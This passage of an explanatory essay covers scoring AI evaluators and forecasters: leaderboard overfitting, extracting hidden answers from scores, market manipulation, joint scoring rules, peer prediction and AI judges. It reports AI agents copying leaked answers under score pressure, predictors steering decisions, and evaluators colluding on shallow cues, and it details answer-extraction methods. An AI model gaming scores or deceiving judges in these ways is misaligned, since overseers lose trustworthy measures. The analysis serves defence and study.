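| Recordings of children's literacy exercises (37 entrants) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 33 | 19 |
| | GPT-5.2 Codex | 19 | 12 |

Clark reports that these agents overfitted more than those in DrivenData's earlier trials. In the wildlife contest, Claude planned to check its models on five different splits of the data but used only one, perhaps to avoid long computations. Later models may do better. The private holdout worked as intended here, since the final ranking revealed overfitting that the agents had missed.

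Some agents use leaked answers to raise their scores. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarises an experiment with 34 tasks and 13 agents, in which a user watched only the score on a public file and kept pressing the agent to raise it. The file contained the correct answers. In 403 runs, agents raised the public score without improving on hidden questions, mostly by copying the answers or training on them. Stronger models did so more often, and greater pressure made them start sooner. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reports a similar stress test. Agents that could examine individual validation examples and were told to maximise their score aggressively found strategies that failed without access to those examples.

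Explicitly telling agents not to use the public answers mostly stopped the copying. This is encouraging for a company that runs its own agents, but in an open market the entrants write the instructions and are paid by score, so they have an incentive to leave that one out.

### Extracting answers from scores

A contestant can also learn hidden answers from nothing but the scores. The simplest case is a contest with n questions, whose answers y are 0 or 1, scored by the average squared error. Submitting 0 for every question gives a score S₀, and submitting 1 for every question gives S₁:

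S₀ = average of y²

S₁ = average of (1 − y)² = 1 − 2 × (average of y) + average of y²

Subtracting one from the other removes the squares, which leaves

average of y = (1 + S₀ − S₁) / 2

If the scores are 0.3 and 0.7, then 30 per cent of the answers are 1. When every answer is 0 or 1, y² equals y, so S₀ alone gives the average. The second submission is needed when answers can lie in between, as they do if the resolver gives probabilities. Even the average alone is useful, because a contestant can raise or lower all their forecasts to match it.

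A contestant can use further submissions to learn individual answers. If 30 of the 100 answers in a contest are 1, the all-zero submission scores 0.3. The contestant then submits 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for the first three questions and 0 for the others. If the answers to those three are 1, 0 and 1, the new score is 0.2921. Each of the eight possible combinations gives a different score, so this one submission reveals all three answers. If the organiser publishes scores to five decimal places, one submission can reveal about eleven answers, and ten submissions are enough for all 100.

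*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2018) describes an attack on a 2017 Kaggle competition to classify medical images for cervical cancer screening into three categories. In the first stage, Kaggle scored each submission on all 512 test images using log loss, where lower is better. Whitehill used these scores to climb the leaderboard without downloading the training images or building a classifier.

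The attack works because each image adds to the total loss −ln of the probability that the contestant gave to its correct category, so the contestant can choose these amounts in advance. In Whitehill's small example, one image adds 2 if it belongs to the first category and 1 if it belongs to the second. For a second image, the amounts are 8 and 4. If the average loss is 3, the total is 6, and only 2 + 4 makes 6, so the first image belongs to the first category and the second image to the second. In the contest, Whitehill first tested the code on one image at a time, then extracted four answers per submission, and finally six.

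Fewer than 100 submissions revealed all 512 answers, which takes about three weeks at the limit of five a day. The loss fell to 0.00000, which put Whitehill fourth out of 848, behind others who had reached the same score earlier. Kaggle then moved to a second stage and based the final ranking on a larger test set. Whitehill could only guess equal probabilities for the new images and dropped to 225th. The 512 extracted answers still made up a quarter of the larger set, which must have helped an entrant with no model finish ahead of more than 600 others. Whitehill concludes that organisers should rank contestants only on examples for which they have never reported a score.

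Another attack works with less precise scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a contestant who submits random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score above 50 per cent, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. Each kept submission matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. If the public leaderboard scores entries on 4,000 questions, 1,000 random submissions should produce a combined entry that gets about 61 per cent of those questions right, but only 50 per cent on the private holdout.

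Hiding which questions count toward the public score does not prevent any of this, because a contestant can change one prediction and see whether the score moves. Buterin's proposal depends on submitters not knowing which questions the jury has answered, and a precise public leaderboard would let them find out. In one of the Deep Funding contests, discussed in a later section, AI assistants did the probing.

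### The Ladder and other defences

Limiting the number of submissions slows extraction, but Whitehill's attack stayed within Kaggle's limit. Rounding the scores reduces how much each one reveals, but Kaggle's five decimal places were far too precise to stop the majority-vote attack. In Blum and Hardt's analysis, the threshold for 4,000 answers is rounding to about 0.016, which would also hide most real improvements.

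The Ladder mechanism limits leaderboard probing by publishing a new score only when a submission clearly beats the contestant's previous best. If the required margin is 0.01 and the best loss so far is 0.30, a submission with a loss of 0.295 leaves the published score at 0.30, while a loss of 0.28 changes it to 0.28. A loss between 0 and 1 can fall by 0.01 at most 100 times, so from nearly all probing submissions the contestant learns only that the loss did not improve enough.

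Blum and Hardt measure the largest gap that ever arises between the published best score and the true loss of the best submission so far. They prove that for k submissions and n public answers, the Ladder very probably keeps this gap below a constant times

(log k / n)^(1/3)

whatever the contestant does. On an ordinary leaderboard, a determined attacker can make it grow in proportion to √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the attacker's effect on an ordinary leaderboard by 10, but multiplies the Ladder's limit by only 1.26. No method can do better than a constant times √(log k / n), so the Ladder is not far from the best possible when n is moderate.

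The guarantee requires a lot of data, because halving the limit takes eight times as many answers. Contestants also lose useful feedback. A practical version of the Ladder sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. With 400 questions, and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the per-question difference, it would hide any improvement in the Brier score smaller than 0.005. A contestant who improves in small steps may see no change in their reported score for weeks.

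The Ladder would make little difference to honest contestants in a large contest. Blum and Hardt used it to recalculate the leaderboards of a Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, and only a few positions in the top ten changed. The differences between most of those top submissions were too small to be statistically significant. Even so, in 2018 Whitehill knew of no contest that used the Ladder.

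The simplest form of the Ladder, which tracks each team separately, assumes that nobody has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of answers needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant controls, so if someone has ten accounts, the organiser needs ten times as many answers. Blum and Hardt describe a stricter form that avoids this assumption by applying the rule to each leaderboard position instead of each team. A later section covers duplicate accounts.

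A related method, Thresholdout, lets an analyst check many ideas against the same hidden data. It compares a model's results on the training data and the hidden data, and reports the hidden result, with random noise added, only when the two clearly differ. In an experiment in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Thresholdout prevented the overfitting that an ordinary holdout allowed. The noise again makes small improvements harder to see.

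A private holdout that the organiser uses once avoids these compromises, but it becomes less reliable if the organiser keeps reporting scores on it. The ARC Prize, a contest on abstract reasoning puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). The organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting, even though no one had seen the tasks. Using new questions in every round removes that risk, but the organiser then has to pay for new answers each time, which is the main expense in a jury-scored market.

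Scoring on future events is the strongest defence, since it rules out both leaked answers and extracting answers from the leaderboard. Kaggle's Optiver contest on closing share prices stopped accepting submissions and then ran the models on prices from the following period. Bönisch and Losaria found that public scores had become nearly perfect while private scores improved only slowly. The investment tournament CrunchDAO also relies on live results. Its *From Dataset #1 to Dataset #2* describes a contest to predict how shares will perform over the next 28 days, in which a 28-day embargo keeps later prices out of the data.

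Scoring predictions against future events is slow. A year contains only 13 separate periods of 28 days, and the questions within each period are closely related because shares tend to rise and fall together. Questions about elections or scientific results can take years to resolve, and the developer will have replaced the model by then. Some questions, such as how much credit a software project deserves, have no future event to settle them.

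## When forecasters can change the price, the outcome or its record

Scoring evaluators on future events stops them from looking up the answers. But under a proper scoring rule, honesty is the best strategy only if evaluators cannot affect the result, and some can. A trader may push a price away from what the evidence supports to mislead the people who read it, or may change the event that settles a bet or the record of that event. A forecast may also change an event because people act on it. Other traders can correct a false price, but once someone has changed the outcome, the market pays traders whose forecasts match it.

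### Moving the price

Some people will accept a loss to make a market show a particular number. A candidate, for example, may want to look like the favourite. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that such traders can make prices more accurate. In their model, the other traders know that a manipulator wants the price near some target, but are unsure what the target is. They correct for the average target they expect, so that average has no effect on the price. The less certain they are about the target, the more an informed trader can earn, so more people make the effort to become informed.

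Under the market scoring rule, that money comes from the manipulator. With b at $100 and a true probability of 0.5, a manipulator who pushes the price from 0.5 to 0.7 expects to lose $8.72, and whoever moves it back expects to gain that amount. The blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* adds that the argument applies when traders expect manipulation. If everyone else's trades stay fixed, a manipulator's purchase can make the price less accurate.

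Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested the idea in a laboratory market in 2006, paying some traders extra according to the contract's price. According to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026), the other traders anticipated the resulting bias and discounted it, so the payments did not make prices less accurate. But a later laboratory experiment found that well-funded traders whose only aim was to manipulate prices could make them uninformative and mislead people who relied on them. The argument depends on informed traders having enough money to take the other side.

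They also need enough to gain, and the reward for reversing a push grows roughly with the square of its size. A push from 0.5 to 0.55 offers only 50 cents to the trader who reverses it. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested pushes of this size on Manifold, a site where users traded for reputation and for winnings they could give to charity. In each of 817 markets, they randomly raised the probability by five percentage points, lowered it by five or left it alone. They then recorded prices hourly for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

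Other traders reversed part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders were harder to move, and so were markets with a counterpart on another site. A second experiment, using a currency that users could exchange for dollars, gave broadly similar results. Rasooly and Rozzi partly attribute the lasting effect to traders learning from prices. Traders who treat the price as evidence can make it more accurate, but they can also preserve an error that someone has planted.

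Larger attempts to move a price are easier to notice, but they may work before anyone corrects them. Early in 2026, after San Jose's mayor Matt Mahan entered the race for governor of California, one Polymarket account spent more than $44,000 betting that he would win. According to a 2026 article in the Thai business paper bangkokbiznews, his probability of winning on the market reached 96 per cent while he polled at about 4 per cent. Other traders gradually brought the price down, but newspapers had already reported a surge of support.

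A poll measures support and a price estimates the chance of winning, so a gap between them doesn't prove manipulation. San José Spotlight reported that Mahan had a 13 per cent chance on Kalshi, in a market with $4 million of bets, when polls had him under 5 per cent. CNN quoted odds from a much smaller Kalshi market, on the next Speaker of the House, with only $16,000 of trading. According to bangkokbiznews, order books in markets of similar size suggest that a manipulator could move the odds by ten percentage points with a few hundred dollars. In ABC News' *2026's elections could test how heavy trading on prediction markets affects races* (2026), Kalshi says that traders who profit from correct odds keep manipulation in check.

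False evidence can also move a price, even if the manipulator never trades. *Gaming the system* (Foster, 2026) reports that in August 2026 several news outlets cited a poll giving Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass an 11-point lead before others exposed it as fake. *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (Allyn, 2026) reports that the stunt may not have been an attempt to rig the betting. An evaluator that reads the news automatically would be exposed to such a poll whatever the poll's purpose.

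Some traders manipulate a price to profit later. In the earlier example of Ana and Ben, Ana expects to gain $8.23 by moving the price from 0.5 to 0.7, which she knows is the true probability. If she first moves the price to 0.4, Ben may take this as bad news and lower it to 0.3. She then raises it to 0.7, and expects to gain $23.74 over her two trades. The trick depends on Ben trusting her first trade. If he knows the true probability and corrects the price himself, Ana expects to lose $10.15 on that trade and he expects to gain $18.38.

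Suspicion of manipulation can harm decisions even when nobody manipulates the market. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports an experiment in which managers could base decisions on market prices. When the market contained manipulators, the managers made too little use of the information that prices still held. Merely suspecting manipulation led them to choose worse policies.

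### Changing the outcome to win the bet

Suppose a trader buys N contracts at price m, then spends K to raise the chance that they pay out to p. The expected profit is

N × (p − m) − K

An election is expensive to change, so K is usually far too large. But many contracts now depend on an asset's price at a particular moment, and a trader can affect that price by buying or selling the asset.

On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin after five minutes is at least as high as at the start. Polymarket took both prices from Chainlink, which combines data from many exchanges. Dai and colleagues found that large one-sided orders then began to reach Binance, the biggest crypto exchange, in the last ten seconds of each period. The net flow of orders in those seconds was about 50 per cent higher than in the months before such contracts existed. The rise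 was 3.9 times as large in periods when the bet was near even and a small change in price could decide it.

The price then moved partly back within ten seconds, by about a quarter in the near-even periods and a tenth in the others. Genuine news would have had a lasting effect. Dai and colleagues also considered whether dealers were buying Bitcoin to hedge against losses on the contracts. A hedging dealer would normally buy gradually as the risk built up and have little reason to buy once the bet was almost settled. But the orders came in a burst at the end, often when one side's probability was already above 90 per cent.

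To estimate the damage, Dai and colleagues selected the tenth of periods, about 1,600, in which the final burst was largest relative to the period's usual trading. In these periods, 821 of roughly 243,000 accounts gained $8.2 million over two months, and ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The 821 were identified by their profits in these same periods, so the group may include some lucky or well-informed traders. But the group roughly broke even in all other periods, which suggests its members were not simply better at predicting Bitcoin.

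Dai and colleagues propose longer contracts as one remedy. In their model, a final push can change the result only if earlier buy and sell orders have nearly balanced. If a fifth of the orders come from traders who know the asset's value, the chance of such a balance is 48 per cent after two orders, 20 per cent after ten and 1 per cent after 100. Consistent with this, Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract raised order flow in the final ten seconds by only about 7 per cent, and the price did not reverse afterwards.

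The other remedy is to settle on an average price. Polymarket announced this change after press reports about the study in July 2026, and from 14 August it averaged the price over the last 60 seconds. A push in the final ten seconds now has only a sixth of its former effect. The table shows how often the less likely side won when a large final burst of orders favoured it, compared with ordinary periods.

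| Market probability of the favourite | Before: underdog wins with a burst | Before: ordinary periods | After: underdog wins with a burst | After: ordinary periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 66.3% | 40.4% | 23.5% | 46.3% |
| 60–70% | 58.8% | 32.2% | 16.0% | 32.9% |
| 70–80% | 49.4% | 18.5% | 22.5% | 24.4% |
| 80–90% | 49.2% | 10.2% | 12.0% | 13.2% |
| 90–100% | 27.1% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

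Upsets could have fallen even if the earlier bursts were not manipulation, because averaging also dilutes genuine last-second news. The orders are better evidence. Final-seconds flow was 30 per cent above its original level in the 79 days before the change and 13 per cent above it in the 79 days after. It also stopped concentrating in near-even periods. The 921 accounts that the same profit test picked out before the change had made $7.4 million in periods with large bursts, and made $8,000 in such periods afterwards. Their profits would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because Dai and colleagues had chosen the accounts for their profits, but that selection does not affect the comparison of orders.

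Averaging works for a price that many people produce continuously, but other records depend on a few officials, who can be pressured. ABC News reports that while officials were counting votes in the June 2026 Los Angeles mayoral primary, online influencers accused them of cheating the Republican candidate, Spencer Pratt, and cited market odds that had favoured him to finish second. Some of the posts carried paid-partnership labels, according to The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026). Kalshi later banned its paid partners from questioning official results, and Maryland's elections chief is barring poll workers from betting on elections. Juries and AI judges, which the next section covers, need similar protection.

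### Insider trading

An insider trades on information that others lack, without necessarily changing the outcome or its record. The trades move the price toward the truth, and the movement lasts, unlike the bursts in the Bitcoin market. An anonymous trader made $400,000 on Polymarket by betting on the downfall of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, whom US forces captured in January 2026 (Schwartz, 2026, *An anonymous Polymarket trader made $400,000 betting on Maduro’s downfall*). If the trader knew of the operation beforehand, the bets made the price more accurate, but they could also have warned Maduro, and they took money from the people who bet the other way.

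Large profits alone do not show that a trader is an insider. The New York Times raised questions about a Polymarket trader's winning bets on Senate races in November 2026. *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory in NYT's 'suspicious' election betting* (Abrams, 2026) found a broader trading history that suggested other explanations.

Insiders can also drive out evaluators that work from public evidence, because those evaluators keep losing to them. People close enough to an event to have private information about it can often change it too. Kalshi fined a congressional candidate in North Carolina and suspended her for three years for trading on her own race, according to ABC News. Any candidate may have private information about their campaign, and one who bet on losing could also lose on purpose.

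### Forecasts that influence what they forecast

A forecast can change an event even if the forecaster does nothing else. Forecasts of inflation affect what people buy, and forecasts of crime affect where police patrol. Election odds could make the predicted result more or less likely. Some voters may vote for the apparent winner, while Maryland's elections chief worries that lopsided odds could keep people at home.

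Suppose that publishing a forecast p makes an event's probability 0.2 + 0.6p. A forecast of 0.3 raises the probability to 0.38, so it is wrong as soon as people read it. The only accurate forecast is 0.5, with an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecast of 1 makes the probability 0.8 and has an expected score of 0.20, which is better. A forecast of 0 makes the probability 0.2 and also scores 0.20. In general, the expected score is

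0.25 − 0.2 × (p − 0.5)²

The accurate forecast therefore has the worst score. Forecasters normally cannot change the part of the Brier score that comes from the event's own uncertainty, but here they can reduce it by making the outcome more certain.

A weaker influence leads to a smaller distortion. If the event's probability is 0.63 + 0.1p, the accurate forecast is 0.7 and the best-scoring one is 0.725.

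*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists economic competition among the processes that could produce AI models whose predictions influence events in their own favour. An open market rewards good scores, so even if no evaluator intended to influence events, it would give more weight to those whose forecasts fulfil themselves. Their influence on the published forecast would grow as a result.

### Joint scoring rules

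Hudson's remedy is to reward each predictor with its own score minus its rivals' average score. With two predictors, one's gain is the other's loss. Making the event more certain raises both scores equally, so the uncertainty term cancels and the rewards depend only on how far each forecast is from the true probability.

Subtracting the rival's score is not enough, however. Suppose that only one of the two forecasts is public, and it again makes the event's probability 0.2 + 0.6p. If the public forecaster says 1 and the rival says 0.5, the probability becomes 0.8. The public forecaster then wins, with an expected Brier score of 0.20 against the rival's 0.25, because the public forecast moved the event's probability away from the rival's forecast.

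Hudson therefore asks the predictors what would happen under each action the decision maker could take. If forecasts affect the outcome only through the decision maker's choice of action, a forecast that assumes a particular action cannot change its own accuracy, but it can still change which action the decision maker chooses. In an example Hudson takes from Othman and Sandholm (2010), the first action has a 50 per cent chance of success and the second has a 25 per cent chance. The decision maker picks the action with the higher forecast chance of success and pays a single predictor according to the log score of its forecast for that action.

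An honest predictor has an expected score of −0.69, because the decision maker takes the first action, which has an even chance of success. If the predictor falsely gives the first action a 20 per cent chance, the decision maker takes the second, which is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56. The lie goes undetected because the decision maker never tries the first action. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule for a single predictor can avoid this problem if it treats all outcomes alike and the decision maker always takes the action that looks best.

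With two competing predictors, a predictor no longer gains from the lie. In Hudson's main version, the decision maker believes the more favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best. If one predictor says 20 per cent for the first action and the other honestly says 50, the decision maker takes the first action, and the liar expects to lose 0.22 to its rival. If both say 20 per cent, they tie at zero, but either could gain 0.22 by telling the truth. Exaggerating how good a bad action is also fails, because the decision maker would take that action and the honest predictor would score better.

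Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the decision maker takes the best action and all the predictors are honest about that action. Among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this.

The proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Real evaluators know different things, and one that knew more than its rivals about an action could expect a positive score only if the decision maker took that action, so it would have a reason to make the action look better than it is. The proof also assumes that predictors care only about their scores. In equilibrium each expects a score of zero, so the organiser would need to offer a fixed payment to attract them, and even a small outside interest in the decision could outweigh the scoring incentive. A later section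 covers evaluators that act together.

Hudson also tested the method on small neural networks that predicted the results of eight possible actions. During training, the networks could learn how their predictions affected a simulated decision maker. Networks trained on their own accuracy became better at predicting the chosen actions but worse at predicting all eight actions overall, because they steered the decision maker toward predictable ones. Networks trained on the zero-sum score improved on both measures, and the decision maker got better results. Zero-sum training also removed the steering from networks that had already learned it. The experiment shows that the incentive can work when predictors learn by trial and error, though it tested this only in a simple artificial setting.

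### Why decision markets need some random choices

In a decision market, traders bet on what would happen under each option, and the organiser uses their prices to choose one. The organiser can settle only the bets on the option it chooses, and typically cancels the rest. Traders can therefore make false claims about an option without losing money if those claims ensure that the organiser rejects it. Even Hudson's basic method gives predictors little reason to be accurate about actions that the decision maker will not take.

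Part of the solution is for the organiser to sometimes choose at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being checked against a real result. Random choice alone is not enough. If the decision maker in the last example takes the better-looking action 95 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent, a single predictor still expects a better score from lying (−0.58) than from telling the truth (−0.69).

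The organiser must also divide each score by the probability of taking the action in question. A score for the likely action then counts about 1.05 times, and one for the unlikely action counts 20 times. For each action, the expected contribution is

probability of taking it × (score / probability of taking it) = score

The probabilities cancel, so the predictor gains nothing by changing them. Honesty now gives an expected total of −1.26, compared with −1.48 for the lie. Hudson credits Chen and colleagues (2011) with proving that random choices can make honest forecasts best for every action, if every action has some chance of being taken.

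This requires the organiser to take the worse-looking option in one decision out of twenty. Making such choices rarer makes the score on each one larger. If the chance is one in a thousand, the score is multiplied by a thousand, and a predictor could owe an enormous sum after one unlucky result. A decision maker also cannot credibly promise to take a disastrous action occasionally. Hudson shows that with competing predictors, the decision maker needs to randomise only among actions it would be willing to take. The predictors then have a strict incentive to be honest about those actions, and the worst actions stay excluded.

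Random choices also help with a problem that remains even when traders forecast honestly. Suppose a company's board replaces its chief executive only when it has private evidence of trouble. Traders may correctly predict low profits if the executive is replaced, even though the replacement would raise profits, because their forecast reflects the trouble behind the decision as well as the decision's effect. If traders know that the board will choose at random, the choice is not evidence of trouble, and the difference between their profit forecasts with and without a replacement measures the replacement's effect.

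A jury-scored market can get the benefit of random selection more easily, because the organiser only has to randomise which questions the jury answers. If the organiser draws the sample without looking at the submissions, evaluators cannot steer the jury away from the questions they answered badly.

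## Paying evaluators when the truth never arrives

No later event will show whether an essay was good, and a research plan that an evaluator called sound may never be carried out. A jury can settle such questions, but its time is expensive, so organisers have looked for cheaper alternatives. They can pay evaluators for agreeing with one another, satisfying an AI judge or winning human readers' approval. Each method selects for accuracy only as long as being accurate is the easiest way to get paid.

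### Paying for agreement

The simplest rule gives two evaluators the same essay and pays each of them $1 if their answers match. Suppose half the essays are good, and each evaluator independently judges 90 per cent of them correctly. Their answers match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of the time, so each earns an average of $0.82 per essay. Two evaluators who call every essay good without reading it always match, so each earns $1 per essay.

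The rule can punish honesty even when the other evaluator is honest. Suppose 80 per cent of essays are good and evaluators are right 70 per cent of the time. An evaluator who thinks an essay is bad should still see a 55 per cent chance that the other will call it good, because most essays are good. That evaluator therefore expects to earn more by answering "good" than by answering honestly.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser fixed this second problem in 2005 with peer prediction. The organiser treats each answer as a forecast of the other evaluator's answer and pays for it with a proper scoring rule. In the last example, "bad" counts as a 45 per cent forecast that the other evaluator will also say "bad", and "good" counts as a 34 per cent forecast that the other will say "bad". Evaluators with each opinion should hold those probabilities, so honesty gets the best expected score if the other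 evaluator is honest too. But the organiser has to know in advance how common good essays are and how accurate the evaluators are. Two evaluators who call everything good also still earn more than two honest ones, with an average Brier score of 0.11 against 0.23.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, removed the reward for calling everything good. Their rule pays two evaluators for agreeing on the same item, minus the expected rate of agreement between their answers to different items. Evaluators who always say "good" agree fully on both shared and different essays, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Tossing a coin also earns zero. The two evaluators who are 90 per cent accurate agree on 82 per cent of shared essays but only half the time on different essays, so they earn 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32.

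In general, if both evaluators have accuracy p and a share g of the items are good, the expected payment is

2 × g × (1 − g) × (2p − 1)²

When the items are evenly split, the payment falls to 0.08 at 70 per cent accuracy, so evaluators earn more for careful work. The payment also shrinks when nearly all the items are alike. If 95 per cent of the essays are good, evaluators with 90 per cent accuracy earn only 0.06, so an organiser looking for rare faults would have to scale the payments up.

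Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honest effort is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more, though one dishonest equilibrium pays the same. If every evaluator reverses their answers, calling good essays bad and bad ones good, the pattern of agreement stays the same and they still earn 0.32. A small chance of being paired with a trustworthy evaluator removes this possibility, because anyone who reverses their answers expects to lose 0.32 when paired with an honest partner of the same accuracy.

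Evaluators can do still better by agreeing about something other than quality. In the theorem, they observe only how good an essay seems, but real evaluators can also see its length. Suppose half the essays are long, and length is unrelated to quality. If all the evaluators call long essays good and short ones bad, they agree on every shared essay and on half of the mismatched ones, so they earn 0.50, more than the honest pair. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that evaluators don't know whom they are paired with and so can't collude, but models with similar training may settle on the same cue without communicating (a later section covers this).

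A few trusted evaluators are not enough to stop others from judging by length. An evaluator who judges by length earns 0.50 when paired with another who does the same, and nothing when paired with an honest one. An honest evaluator earns 0.32 when paired with another honest one, and nothing when paired with one who judges by length. Honesty therefore pays better only if trusted evaluators cover more than 61 per cent of the items.

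An organiser who can check some items would do better to pay only for agreement with the trusted evaluator. Honest answers then match 82 per cent of the time and length-based ones 50 per cent, however few items the organiser checks. In a 2016 paper subtitled "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse", Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argued that peer prediction can be worse than using the limited checks alone. Dasgupta and Ghosh think random checks are wasteful at a large scale. If the organiser checks one answer in a hundred, the payment for each checked answer has to be about a hundred times the usual amount to justify the same effort. Buterin's jury uses random checks, so it also has this cost.

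Later designs offer stronger guarantees. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) presents one in which truth-telling is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others do. Such a guarantee gives evaluators a reason to report their opinions honestly, but they may still have based those opinions on an essay's length instead of its argument.

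### Asking people to predict other people's answers

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, can reward a minority opinion. Each participant gives their own answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer then earns

ln(actual share / predicted share)

If 40 per cent of participants call a research plan sound and everyone predicted that 25 per cent would, the answer "sound" scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. "Flawed" scores ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22, even though most people chose it. A separate proper scoring rule rewards accurate predictions.

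The method works because people can reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who thinks the plan is sound expects more people to call it sound than someone who thinks it is flawed would. They therefore expect the group to underestimate how many people share their view, so their honest answer is the most likely to be surprisingly common.

Honesty is the best-paying equilibrium, but as Dasgupta and Ghosh point out, the proof requires the number of people answering each question to grow without limit. A later version works with small groups, but it again lets everyone earn the maximum by giving the same answer every time. Even the original version pays people for sincere opinions, which may be wrong.

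### Markets that settle themselves

A prediction market can also use its own last forecast in place of an outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which forecasters arrive one at a time and see all earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability. If that probability is 5 per cent, for example, the market closes after 20 forecasts on average. The organiser then applies the market scoring rule as if the final forecast were the true probability.

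In the earlier example, Ana moved the probability from 0.5 to 0.7, which earned her $33.65 if the event happened and cost her $51.08 if it didn't. If no event will ever settle the question and the last forecast is 0.8, she receives

0.8 × $33.65 − 0.2 × $51.08 = $16.70

If the last forecast is 0.6, she loses 24 cents. She does well if later forecasters, who have more evidence, confirm most of her change.

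A forecaster near the end could profit by misleading the last one, since few others would have time to correct the error. The organiser therefore pays the last few forecasters a flat fee. The market closes at random, so forecasters don't know whether they will get the flat fee. Early forecasters have little to gain from misleading the others, because later evidence will outweigh a false report.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium. Forecasters also can't profit by all repeating the starting forecast, because everyone scored under the rule would then earn zero. The proof assumes that forecasters are fully rational, start from the same beliefs and hold separate pieces of evidence whose errors are independent given the truth. AI evaluators could easily violate the last assumption. If twenty copies of one model forecast in turn from the same information,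 the twentieth has no more evidence than the first, and its forecast is a poor substitute for the truth.

Simpler versions have even less support. Some researchers have suggested settling an ordinary market at its own closing price. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) compares such a market to a bubble, because the contract has no value beyond what traders expect others to pay. It describes one market, on whether scientific findings would replicate, that was settled this way because the replications took too long. The prices correctly predicted 75 per cent of the replications, but the traders had believed that real results would settle their bets. Srinivasan and colleagues report that there have been few experiments on methods that do without verification in general, and that the results are mixed.

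### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models that write full answers. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant is to give a particular answer, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The organiser scores the second participant by how much its answer improved the prediction:

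ln(probability with the answer) − ln(probability without it)

The participant earns 0.47 if the expert's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and loses 0.51 if it falls to 0.3 instead. The idea is that someone who knows the right answer to a tricky question can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who doesn't know it is less help in predicting the answers of those who do.

The expert can be much weaker than the models it helps to score. Qiu and colleagues took a model with 8 billion parameters that harmful training had made less truthful. Training it on peer prediction scores restored most of the lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters. They also compared the method with an AI judge that rates answers directly. The judge did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the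 models were more than 100 times the size of the expert.

These results are encouraging, but they don't rule out dishonest equilibria. The theory shows that honesty is one of the highest-scoring equilibria, not the only one, and it requires either shared beliefs or a large and varied pool of models. A false belief that most participants share would score well because it would help the expert predict their answers. The model was also trained on 120,000 pairs of answers that the organisers had collected and scored beforehand, so unlike competitors in an open market, it couldn't try new answers to find ones that raised the score without being true.

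### AI judges

An AI judge can give a verdict on every submission for a few pennies, but without a reference answer it may accept a wrong answer because it sounds convincing. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) cites Zhou's measurements of a judge under two conditions. The judge accepted 71.9 per cent of wrong answers when it reasoned step by step with the submitted answer in front of it, but only 1.2 per cent when it had to solve the problem and commit to its own answer before seeing the submission.

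Gozel tested the effect of repeatedly selecting work that such a judge scores highly. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote small computer programs and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them, using the recommended settings of a popular evaluation tool. In each of twelve rounds, Sonnet wrote eight programs, and the two with the best scores served as examples for the next round. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from the judge. Hidden tests, which did not affect selection, measured whether the programs worked.

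One task was to merge overlapping intervals of numbers. In the first run, 90 of the 96 programs scored highly but failed the hidden tests, and in the second run 93 did. The winning program merged intervals that don't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge found the faulty line, described what it did and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. Nobody had tried to deceive the judge, but selecting programs by score was enough to spread the error.

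Making the judge answer first helped only where its own answer was right. The table shows how many programs out of 96 scored highly while failing the hidden tests.

| Task | Ordinary judge | Judge that answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations written as text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the second task, the judge's own solution accepted badly written durations. In one run, the programs ended up exactly as accurate as that solution but scored close to perfect.

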